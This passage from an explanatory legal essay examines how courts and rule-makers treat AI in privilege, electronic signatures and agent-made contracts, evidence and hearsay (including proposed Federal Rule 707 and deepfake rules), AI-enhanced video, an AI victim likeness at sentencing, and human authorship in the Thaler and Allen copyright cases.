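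Heppner's purpose was a closer question, since he said he had used Claude to help him talk to his lawyers. Rakoff replied that because the lawyers had not told him to use it, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If they had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can.

Some commentators had argued that typing into a chatbot is more like using an online word processor than communicating with anyone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not create privilege either. That is true, but notes that a client writes for a lawyer can be privileged, and Rakoff distinguished Heppner's because he had first shared them with "a third-party, Claude". The third party that could disclose them was Anthropic, so the ruling is more convincing where it relies on the privacy policy than where it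 treats Claude as a third party. It would have less force where a provider had promised to keep conversations confidential.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. He had support from *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a case not about AI, in which a magistrate judge in the same district protected a litigant's own preparations without requiring that a lawyer direct them. Rakoff was not bound by that decision and disagreed with it, because he thought the doctrine's purpose was to protect lawyers' thinking. Under the approach in *Shih*, Heppner would have had a much better claim, whether he had written the reports himself or had Claude write them. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) objects to commentary suggesting that any use of generative AI on a legal matter waives privilege, since Rakoff applied traditional rules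 that do not depend on the technology.

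## Who has signed when software produces the signature?

A chatbot can draft a contract, but the law requires some contracts to be signed. A signature counts only if a person has adopted the document, though courts stopped insisting that the person make the mark personally long before software could sign anything.

In 1935 an English judge accepted a will signed with a thumbprint, remarking that it was "no worse than a cross", and in 1954 the Court of Appeal accepted a rubber stamp as a signature. But handwriting alone is not enough. In 1999 an Alberta judge asked whether a man who was only trying out a new pen on a blank sheet would have signed a contract. *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (Leurer and Barrington-Foote, 2024), a Canadian judgment about a thumbs-up emoji, cites these cases.

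In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has enacted, and the federal E-SIGN Act (2000) both define an electronic signature as an electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that is attached to or logically associated with a record and "executed or adopted by a person with the intent to sign the record". Almost any mark can qualify, but a person must make or adopt it with the intent to sign.

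### Two automatic lines in an email

Nilesh Mehta was a director of a company that owed money to a Portuguese bed maker. According to the law firm CMS, he asked an employee to email the bed maker's solicitors, offering his personal guarantee for £25,000. *Electronic signatures* in Law Gazette notes that he did not dispute authorising the offer. But the Statute of Frauds requires a signature on a guarantee, and his name was not in the body of the email. The bed maker relied on his email address in the header as his signature.

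In *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes SA* (2006), Judge Pelling held that the email address Mehta's service provider had added automatically was not a signature. The judge called it the equivalent of a fax or telex number, according to Pinsent Masons. A surname, initials or possibly a pseudonym could be a signature, but only if somebody had put it there to authenticate the document.

The 2019 case began with a dispute over a right of way to a small plot with a jetty on Lake Windermere. The two sides' solicitors settled it by email, agreeing that the neighbours would buy the plot for £175,000. The owner, Christine Rees, later denied that the deal bound her. A contract for land needs a signature, and her solicitor, David Tear, had not typed his name. Microsoft Outlook had added it as a footer, with his job title and contact details.

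In *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), Pearce held that Tear had signed his email. He applied Pelling's test from Mehta's case, which was whether somebody had applied the name with "authenticating intent". Software had inserted the text in both cases, but the results differed because somebody at Tear's firm had deliberately set Outlook to end his emails with his name. Tear knew that it would, and he typed "Many thanks" just above where the name would appear. Nobody had chosen Mehta's email address as a way of vouching for his offer.

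The legal scholar Stephen Mason, whom the Canadian judges quote, thinks *Mehta* was wrong because the "From" line exists to identify the sender. His argument is fair on identity, since senders expect recipients to see where an email came from. It is weaker on acceptance, because the same address appears on every message, including a refusal.

Rees argued that an ordinary person would not call an automatic footer a signature. Pearce replied that ordinary usage had changed and that Outlook calls the function "Signature". He also noted that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender typed the name or the program added it. Under his test, somebody's decision must have caused the name to appear, but he was willing to infer that decision from how the email looked. The facts limit what the ruling supports, because Tear's standing instruction to Outlook supplied only his name, and he wrote the terms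 above it himself.

### A thumbs-up

In March 2021 a grain buyer in Saskatchewan texted a farmer, Chris Achter, a photograph of the front page of a contract for 87 tonnes of flax at $17 a bushel, with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji. His crop failed, and by the end of November the price had reached $41. The buyer sued, and Achter's company relied on a statute, descended from the Statute of Frauds, that barred courts from enforcing the contract without a signature.

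The trial judge awarded the buyer $82,200.21, and in December 2024 the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan upheld the award by two votes to one. Chief Justice Leurer, for the majority, treated the emoji and the data identifying Achter's phone together as the signature. The emoji conveyed agreement, and the data showed whose it was. Achter may not have known that his reply legally counted as signing, but it was enough that he meant to agree and knew the message would identify him. He had approved earlier contracts with texts such as "yup" and "looks good", according to the Supreme Court of Canada's web page *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025). Leurer left open whether an emoji would be enough between strangers.

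Justice Barrington-Foote agreed that there was a contract but not that Achter had signed it. In his view, signing means writing one's name or a mark that stands for it, and the identifying data were only the address of a text message. Achter had left the signature space on the contract form empty and had once said that he did not know how to sign on his phone. The judge thought the majority's approach would turn any text meaning "yes" into a signed document and ignore one purpose of signing, which is to make people notice that they are committing themselves.

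The dissent explains the word better, because signing normally involves more than agreeing. The majority's answer was easier to accept on these facts, since Achter had made several contracts this way and hardly needed the warning. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal, but that does not mean it endorsed the majority's view.

### The autopen

An autopen is a machine that moves a pen to reproduce a person's signature. The US Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". The Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) concluded that the president could do this by directing a subordinate to affix the president's signature, for example by autopen.

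The argument was that "sign" had an established legal meaning when the Constitution was written, and that this meaning included signing by another person's hand. An English judge had held in 1701 that if a man authorised somebody else to write his name on a bill of exchange, it was as if he had written it himself. The Statute of Frauds expressly allowed signatures by authorised agents. In another opinion, the Justice Department (2011) contrasted "sign" with "presented" and "return", words in the same part of the Constitution that did not seem to have such a legal history. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?* discusses President Obama's plan to have his signature affixed to a bill while he was abroad.

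Under the 2005 opinion, a president may delegate the act of affixing the signature to a bill but not the decision to approve it.

That distinction matters in the dispute over President Biden's pardons. Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025) reports that in March 2025 President Trump declared pardons for members of the congressional committee on the January 6 attack, among others, void because Biden had used an autopen. In December he extended the claim to other documents signed that way, according to Jacobson's *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons* (2025). But JURIST's *US President Trump claims Biden's pardons void due to autopen signatures* quotes Trump as saying that "more importantly, he did not know anything about them". Whether Biden knew of and approved the pardons matters more than whether a machine signed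 them, since a signature forged by hand without his approval would have been no better.

No court appears to have ruled on the claim. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the government would first have to take a formal step, such as rearresting someone Biden had pardoned, who could then cite an 1869 ruling that nobody can revoke a completed pardon. The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* quotes a supporter of the challenge who accepts that the administration would have to prove Biden's ignorance. The 2005 opinion is only indirectly relevant because it concerned bills, and the pardon clause does not mention signing.

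Private law allows more delegation than the 2005 opinion does, since people have long been able to let an agent both make the decision and sign. A landowner can authorise somebody to find a tenant, settle the rent and sign the lease. The authority must still come from the landowner, and the agent is a person who can be asked what that authority covered.

### Terms the user never saw

By late 2026, consumers could use AI agents to buy things and send email through accounts they had connected. Suppose Anna, the singer, asks her agent to hire a rehearsal studio for less than $300. It finds one, ticks a box marked "I agree" and pays. Under the studio's terms, which Anna has never seen, the booking renews every month and any dispute goes to private arbitration.

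The American statutes of 1999 and 2000 both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Unlike the landowner's agent, such a program is a tool, because it is not a legal person. The Uniform Act provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The studio's checkout page is also an electronic agent, so a contract can form even though nobody was watching.

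The signature must still be linked to Anna. The E-SIGN Act protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it leaves the test for attribution to other law. The Uniform Act attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act. In one example from its commentary, a person programs a computer to order goods within set parameters, and the computer puts the person's name on the order. Anna's $300 booking fits this example well, but the monthly renewal does not, because she limited the price of one booking and said nothing about others.

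The studio would reply, correctly, that people often accept terms without reading them. American courts enforce unread online terms if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause partly because the notice was in tiny grey print. Software can read such print easily, so a court could treat Anna as having received notice, just as it treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns. Or it could find that she had no notice, because the rule about conspicuous print exists to protect human readers and no human saw this page. The second view seems better for a consumer, at least where the agent did not show her the terms. The Uniform Act's rule on mistakes gives her little help, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and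 her own agent made this one.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, deals more directly with surprises. It is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If Anna's agent booked the studio for 300 days in a row, she would have a strong case under this rule, provided the studio should have noticed. The rule helps her less with the renewal clause, because she expected her agent to accept some terms and was surprised by what they contained.

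### Whose knowledge counts?

Sometimes the outcome depends on what a contracting party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide this for contracts made by two computer programs. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through software that set its prices automatically. In April 2017 a lapse by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. With too few orders to calculate a price, B2C2's program used a preset one, and trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

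Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price, and that a party who knows of such a mistake cannot hold the other to the bargain. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always responding to the same input in the same way, so what mattered was what the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew. It found that he had not set the fallback price to exploit a mistake, and the trades stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

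The majority's approach does not work well for Anna's agent. A generative system may respond differently to the same page on different days, and its developers wrote no rule about rehearsal studios. Suppose the studio meant to charge $300 but mistyped the price as $3, and the agent booked at once. The developers did not know about the booking and Anna did not know the price, so under the majority's test nobody knew of the mistake and she would probably keep the bargain. Lord Mance's question can still be answered, because anyone who saw the confirmation would suspect an error.

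No court appears to have decided whether a generative agent's acceptance binds the consumer who uses it. For ordinary purchases within the user's instructions, the existing American rules probably lead to a contract. The position is less certain where a statute requires a signature. Suppose Anna's agent emails an offer to guarantee a friend's debt, and her account adds her usual footer. The recipient sees what the solicitor in *Neocleous* saw, and on Pearce's objective approach Anna seems to have signed. Yet Pearce relied on the sender's knowledge that the name was going onto the email, and Anna did not know that there was an email. She also had no chance to stop and think, which was Barrington-Foote's reason for requiring more than a "yes". A court should therefore hesitate to call this her signature unless she had authorised a guarantee. If the agent had shown her the text and waited for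 her approval, it would have done no more than an autopen does.

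## Can a machine be a witness or make a statement?

If Anna and the rehearsal studio go to court over the monthly renewal, the AI agent that made the booking will probably have the fullest record of what happened, but it could not testify. In an American federal court, a witness must have personal knowledge of the matter and must swear or affirm to tell the truth.

These requirements exist because courts have ways of testing people. Cross-examination lets the other side probe a witness's perception, memory and honesty in front of the judge or jury, and the threat of a perjury prosecution gives the witness a reason to be careful. Nobody can prosecute a program for perjury, and an oath would not change its output.

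The rule against hearsay extends the same demand to people who spoke outside the courtroom. Suppose the studio's manager testifies that a receptionist told him Anna had accepted the renewal. The claim depends on the receptionist's hearing and honesty, but the receptionist is absent and Anna's lawyer can cross-examine only the manager. If the studio offers the receptionist's words to prove that Anna accepted, the court will exclude them unless one of many exceptions applies.

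### Only a person can be a declarant

Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence defines a "declarant" as "the person who made the statement", and a statement as an assertion that a person intended to make. Output that a machine produces by itself therefore has no declarant, and the hearsay rule does not exclude it. As a result, it can reach a jury more easily than a person's out-of-court remark.

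The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to a blood test in *United States v. Washington* (2007). Police had stopped a driver, and technicians ran his blood through a chromatograph, an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The instrument printed about twenty pages of data. The laboratory's director, who had not run the test, testified that the data showed alcohol and the drug PCP. The driver argued that he had a right to cross-examine the technicians.

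The majority disagreed because the technicians had made no statement about what was in the blood. They could not have known it from their own observation and could only have read the same printout. If somebody had set the instrument up wrongly, the driver could challenge the results under the rules on authentication, which require a party to show that an exhibit is what the party says it is. Judge Michael dissented, pointing out that there would have been no data without the technicians, who had handled the sample and run the test. His objection has force where two people's blood samples may have been confused, since the printout can't reveal that.

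The decision in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) concerned a pin on a Google Earth satellite image. The defendant, charged with re-entering the United States illegally, said that border agents had arrested him while he was still in Mexico. An agent testified that she had noted the coordinates of the arrest from a handheld GPS device. Prosecutors then produced the image, which showed the pin, labelled with those coordinates, on the American side of the border.

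Judge Kozinski, writing for the Ninth Circuit, explained that the image made no assertion but the pin did, because it marked where the coordinates lay. The pin would be hearsay if a person had placed and labeled it, but not if the program had placed it after someone typed in the coordinates. The trial record did not show which had happened, so the court took judicial notice (accepted a readily checkable fact without proof) that the program had placed it. The agent who supplied the coordinates was in court for questioning, so this case is easier than one in which software also supplies the facts.

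### The people who run the test

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The US Supreme Court applies this right to "testimonial" statements, roughly those that people make for use as evidence. The hard cases involve laboratory reports, in which a person describes what a machine registered.

In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drink-driving case, the analyst who had tested the blood was on unpaid leave, and the prosecution called a colleague who had not taken part in the test. The state's courts had allowed this, reasoning that the analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken and that he had followed the proper procedure, and only he could answer questions about those claims. Justice Sotomayor,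 concurring, noted that the prosecution had not offered the machine's raw output alone, so the Court did not decide the question in *Washington*.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) closed off a way around that ruling. A substitute expert had given his own opinion about seized drugs, relying on an absent analyst's notes and report. The Court held that an expert who passes on an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion is offering them as true, because they support the opinion only if they are true. According to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, lower courts are split over whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it. Most apparently hold that *Smith* forbids this.

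A language model could make it easier to hide that evidence depends on an analyst who does not testify. Suppose a laboratory feeds the analyst's notes into a model, which writes a conclusion, and prosecutors offer the conclusion as machine output. The conclusion would have no value as evidence unless the notes were true, so by the reasoning in *Smith* the accused should still be able to question the analyst. Otherwise prosecutors could avoid having a witness questioned by passing the witness's words through software.

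### A machine trained on what people wrote

The *Washington* majority assumed that when a machine gives a false answer, either the machine or its input is at fault. That is a fair assumption about a chromatograph, but a language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it can produce a false sentence while working as designed. Showing that the system was working properly would therefore prove very little about whether the sentence is true.

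Federal courts have authenticated machine output under Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party show that a process "produces an accurate result". That test suits an instrument that performs one task, but a language model may be reliable about arithmetic and unreliable about a rehearsal studio's opening hours, so an overall accuracy figure wouldn't help much. Critics also fault the rule for confusing whether an exhibit is genuine with whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses whether to abolish it.

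The model's text also comes indirectly from human statements, and how much this should matter depends on how direct the connection is. If the log of Anna's agent records that the receptionist called the renewal optional, the log repeats one person's assertion. A court should treat the receptionist as the declarant, just as it would if a human assistant had taken the note. If Anna types a sentence and has software speak it, she is the declarant, like a person who labels a map pin by hand.

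A declarant is much harder to find when a chatbot answers from its training, for instance by saying that studios in the city usually renew bookings monthly. Many people's writing shaped that answer, but none of them asserted it. Calling it hearsay would fit the reason for the rule, since nobody can test the people behind the words, but it would also exclude the answer without anyone asking whether the system is good at such questions. The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

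The other side can at least run the system again with different questions. Contradictory answers are evidence about its reliability, though the provider may have updated the system since the original answer. This is closer to testing an instrument than to questioning a witness. Yet in a draft note on AI evidence, the committee suggests that a lawyer might point out a system's earlier inconsistent answers, much as Rule 806 allows for an absent declarant, even though the system is not a declarant.

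### "Otherwise than by a person"

In English criminal law, too, only a person can make a "statement", which section 115 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines as a representation of fact or opinion "made by a person by whatever means". Section 129 covers representations of fact made "otherwise than by a person", such as by a machine. If the accuracy of such a representation depends on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly, a court may admit it as evidence of the fact only if that information is proved to be accurate.

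The section works well for ordinary software. If a clerk types sales figures into an accounting program and prosecutors rely on the total, they must prove that the figures were accurate. The section does not apply to a camera that measures a car's speed without human input.

With a language model, the result depends on what counts as the supplied information. If it includes the training text, as the word "indirectly" suggests, no party could prove that billions of sentences were accurate, and the model's factual claims would never be admissible. If it means only the prompt, a party could easily satisfy the section and still offer a falsehood, because a model can answer an accurate prompt falsely. A judge could avoid both results by deciding what the particular answer depended on. A summary of a bank statement depends mostly on the statement, while an answer to a general question depends mostly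 on the training text.

Section 129 covers only representations of fact, whereas section 115 also mentions opinion. A model's opinion that the same person wrote two letters therefore seems to fall outside section 129, and a court would have to control it through the rules on expert evidence. Section 129 also preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. English courts apply a similar presumption to computers, which helped the Post Office convict sub-postmasters using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system.

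### Proposed Federal Rule 707

American rule-makers approached the gap through the rules on expert testimony. Rule 702 allows an expert's opinion only if it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. But the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers a facial-recognition match through an employee who only ran the software.

Law360 quotes an early draft of Rule 707 that would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The draft exempted "basic scientific instruments". A version with the same structure was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

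Many of the objections concerned the term "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) observed that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her phrase is better because it names the feature that makes the evidence resemble an expert's opinion, and so excludes a printed email, which comes from a machine but contains none of the machine's conclusions.

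Other critics rejected the comparison with human experts altogether. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707 (2026)*, by a former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section, argues that AI outputs "do not constitute testimony and do not express human opinion". A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet similarly objects to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of algorithms. They are right that a machine is not a witness, but the draft's test was whether Rule 702 would apply if a person had reached the same conclusion, which does not require the machine to be one. This is effectively a deeming provision, because it requires courts to treat one thing in law as if it were another.

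Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that the law already allows them to. Some commentators thought the rule was premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

The committee rewrote Rule 707 in May 2026. The new draft covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances other proof would be enough, such as validation studies showing a low rate of error. The draft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing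 real or virtual environments". That definition arguably includes a thermostat, but the rule would apply only to output that resembles expert opinion.

According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee did not send this draft out for comment because it wanted to hear from technical experts first, and in June its parent committee took no further action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Later in the year, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 was still a draft in late 2026.

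A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected deepfakes. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes eight kinds of fact that the committee's reporter suggested a challenger might use, including odd metadata and gaps in the record of who held the file. At most two concern what a person can see or hear in the exhibit, so in practice the draft tests how the exhibit was made. It needs to do so because a panellist from OpenAI told the committee in October 2026 that she did not expect a scientific method of detecting AI images.

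The committee has held this draft back too, because courts have seen few such disputes. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a picture, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure can't include fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to a federal indictment that prosecutors later dropped. The fabrication may or may not have involved AI.

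*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur 2026) reports a proposal by Ontario's rule-makers under which a judge could require a party to identify the AI system behind disclosed material, its training data and its prompts. If a court finds that material is AI-generated and that the party did not disclose this, it would presume the material inadmissible. Justice Lauwers, who chairs the committee, would not force a party to reveal prompts, which may be privileged, but warns that judges may reject the evidence without them. He gives the example of asking an AI system to assess an employee's productivity or the employee's *lack* of productivity. A court can hear whether a lawyer's question to a witness is slanted, but the prompt behind AI output may not be in evidence.

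### Pixels that no camera registered

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge near Seattle had to decide whether jurors could see a video that AI software had enhanced. Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a shooting outside a bar in 2021 and said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander's phone video of part of the shooting was blurred, and a video producer working for the defence put it through a commercial program that uses AI to sharpen and enlarge footage.

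The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The defence's expert did not know which videos the developers had used to train the program. Judge McCullough excluded the enhanced version in March 2024. Washington State requires a novel scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant community. He took that community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted this method, rather than film-makers, who used such tools. He also thought that the program displayed what the model "thinks" should be shown, and that arguing over it would produce a trial within the trial.

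Older ways of enlarging an image also add pixels, so little follows from the number sixteen. They usually calculate each new pixel from its neighbours in the same picture, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. A trained model fills gaps partly from what it learned from other footage. If it sharpens a blur into a hand holding a gun, the gun may come from that footage. The enhanced clip was part record and part depiction, and the jury could not have told which parts were which. The ruling did not affect the original clip.

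The defence had offered the video as evidence, so the judge's caution worked against the accused. The decision came from a single trial court and does not bind other courts. It would also carry less weight against a tool whose developers had published its training data and error rates.

### A dead man's forgiveness

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written. The likeness first explained that AI had recreated him from his picture and voice profile, and later told Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness.

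Under Rule 801's definition, the declarant would be Wales, because she wrote the assertions and the software only delivered them. Judge Lang, however, attributed the words to her brother, Pelkey. Hearsay was not the issue, since judges at a sentencing hearing may consider much that a jury may not. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes Lang as saying that he loved the AI and felt that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" was genuine. He imposed ten and a half years, the most the law then allowed, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

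On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The three judges answered that the video "does not reflect actual events" and came from the sister's imaginings. In their view it removed the distinction between what a family believes a victim would have said and the victim's own voice. The figure had also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey, and they thought no disclaimer could cure that. They did not object to the real footage of him in the video.

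Wales has a fair reply. She told 404 Media that no jury saw the video and that the judge mentioned it once in about half an hour, though the opinion quotes several references to it. A message of forgiveness may also not have hurt Horcasitas, and the appeal judges conceded that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence. Because he had not objected at the hearing, he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard, and the judges' finding of prejudice is the weakest part of the ruling.

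Their account of the video itself is much stronger. An experienced judge was told at the start that he was watching an AI recreation, yet he treated a script by the dead man's sister as evidence of what the man had felt. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, quotes the sister, Wales, as saying that "Chris' sentiment does not change". She is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing.

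## Must an "author" or "inventor" be a human being?

Under copyright law, Stacey Wales would clearly be the author of the speech she wrote for her dead brother's likeness. Authorship is harder to settle when software supplies what the law protects, such as the composition of a picture or the wording of a poem. Patent law raises the same difficulty with the word "inventor". Both fields give the first rights in a creation to the person it came from, and cases in both have now involved creations that apparently came from no person.

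Since 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has filed patent and copyright applications around the world that name his own AI system as the sole inventor or author. Most people who want to own something they made with AI instead play down the machine's part. Courts mostly took Thaler's account of the facts as given, so their rulings differ mainly because the statutes differ and judges read them differently.

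### A picture by the "Creativity Machine"

In 2019 Thaler applied to register US copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the "Creativity Machine" as the author, said it had created the picture autonomously, and named himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because "a human being did not create the work". A district court upheld the refusal, as did a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

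The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" but does not define "author". Judge Millett therefore worked out the meaning from what other provisions take for granted:

- Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
- It usually lasts for the author's life and 70 years more.
- An author who has sold a copyright can later cancel the sale, and after the author's death that power passes to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
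- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- An unpublished work has protection whatever its author's nationality or domicile, which presupposes that authors have them.
- People become joint authors by intending to merge their contributions, and in Millett's words, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything."
- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

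These points vary greatly in strength. Millett conceded that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning the copyright, which weakens the argument from property. The signature rule is also weak evidence, because it applies to owners, and many owners are companies that sign through their staff. The rules about life and family are better evidence, though the Act also sets a fixed term for works that employees make for an employer (95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first), and Congress could have used the same term for machines. Intention is the strongest point because it concerns the making of the work, while most of the others concern what happens to the property afterwards. Millett did not treat any one provision as decisive. She argued that if "machine" replaced "author" throughout, the Act would refer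 to a machine's widow and a machine's nationality.

She also noted that the head of the Copyright Office told Congress in 1966 that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship, and that the Office's 1973 manual required a work to owe its origin to a human agent. In 1978 a commission set up by Congress to study new technology concluded that a computer, "like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument". The court inferred that Congress had adopted this settled understanding when it passed the 1976 Act. The court acknowledged that the commission reported two years too late to be direct evidence of that, although its earlier meetings pointed the same way. The commission's reasoning is also outdated, because it assumed that a computer does only what somebody directs it to do. But it is still evidence of how people used the word "author" in 1976, and the court was looking for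 the word's meaning at that time.

The Act does not expressly limit authors to human beings, and Thaler cited a 2023 dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". The court answered that a dictionary definition in Thaler's favor cannot outweigh the rest of the statute. It did not mention that the definition was published 47 years after the Act.

Thaler had a better argument from works made for hire, since the Act lets companies and governments be authors. Millett replied that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author". On her reading, a human creates the work and the law instantly passes the status of author to the employer, so the clause is a deeming provision that still needs a human author. This reading explains the word "considered" well. It also defeated Thaler's alternative claim that the machine was his employee, because there was no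 human authorship to pass on.

Thaler also argued that the rule would discourage people from developing creative machines. The court thought that was a question for Congress, and cited the 1908 piano-roll decision for the idea that Congress accepts a court's reading of a statute by leaving the statute unchanged. The citation is a little awkward, since Congress changed the result of that case a year later.

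The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. The court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, or whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office. The judges said that the human-authorship rule does not bar copyright in works made with AI, provided the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. Those may be three different people, and the court had no reason to choose among them.

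In May 2025 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case after no judge asked for a vote. Thaler, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, then asked the Supreme Court whether a work that an AI system outputs "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person can have copyright. On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary that welcomes the decision, predicts that it will have little practical effect. An applicant can avoid Thaler's problem by naming a human author, and the dispute then becomes whether that person contributed enough.

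### More than 600 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), he used more than 600 prompts to refine the image. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued.

In a January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) argued that Allen had picked his favourite from the images Midjourney produced, and that this "machine-made image is not copyrightable". He had then "modestly revised" it with Photoshop and image-enlarging software. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) explains the Office's position that an applicant like Allen must limit the claim to his own contributions. The Office registers works on those terms and has accepted hundreds that include AI-generated material.

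Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. Like the photographer in the Oscar Wilde case, Allen can say that he chose a subject, a style and a mood. But that photographer could see Wilde and knew roughly what moving a lamp would do, whereas somebody who rewords a prompt has to wait to see the result. Allen might answer that wildlife photographers also take hundreds of pictures and keep one, but each of those pictures shows what was in front of a lens that the photographer had aimed.

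The 600 prompts are therefore ambiguous evidence. They show persistence, which American copyright law does not reward in itself, and they might even suggest that Allen had little control, since a person who could direct the result precisely would have needed fewer attempts. He would do better to show which instructions produced which features of the final picture. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick and took seven prompts to make. A court that counted prompts would have to choose a threshold between seven and 600 without guidance from the statute.

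Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* notes that the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting Allen's motion for judgment. The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and Judge Martínez appears not to have ruled by early December.

### A user as author in Beijing

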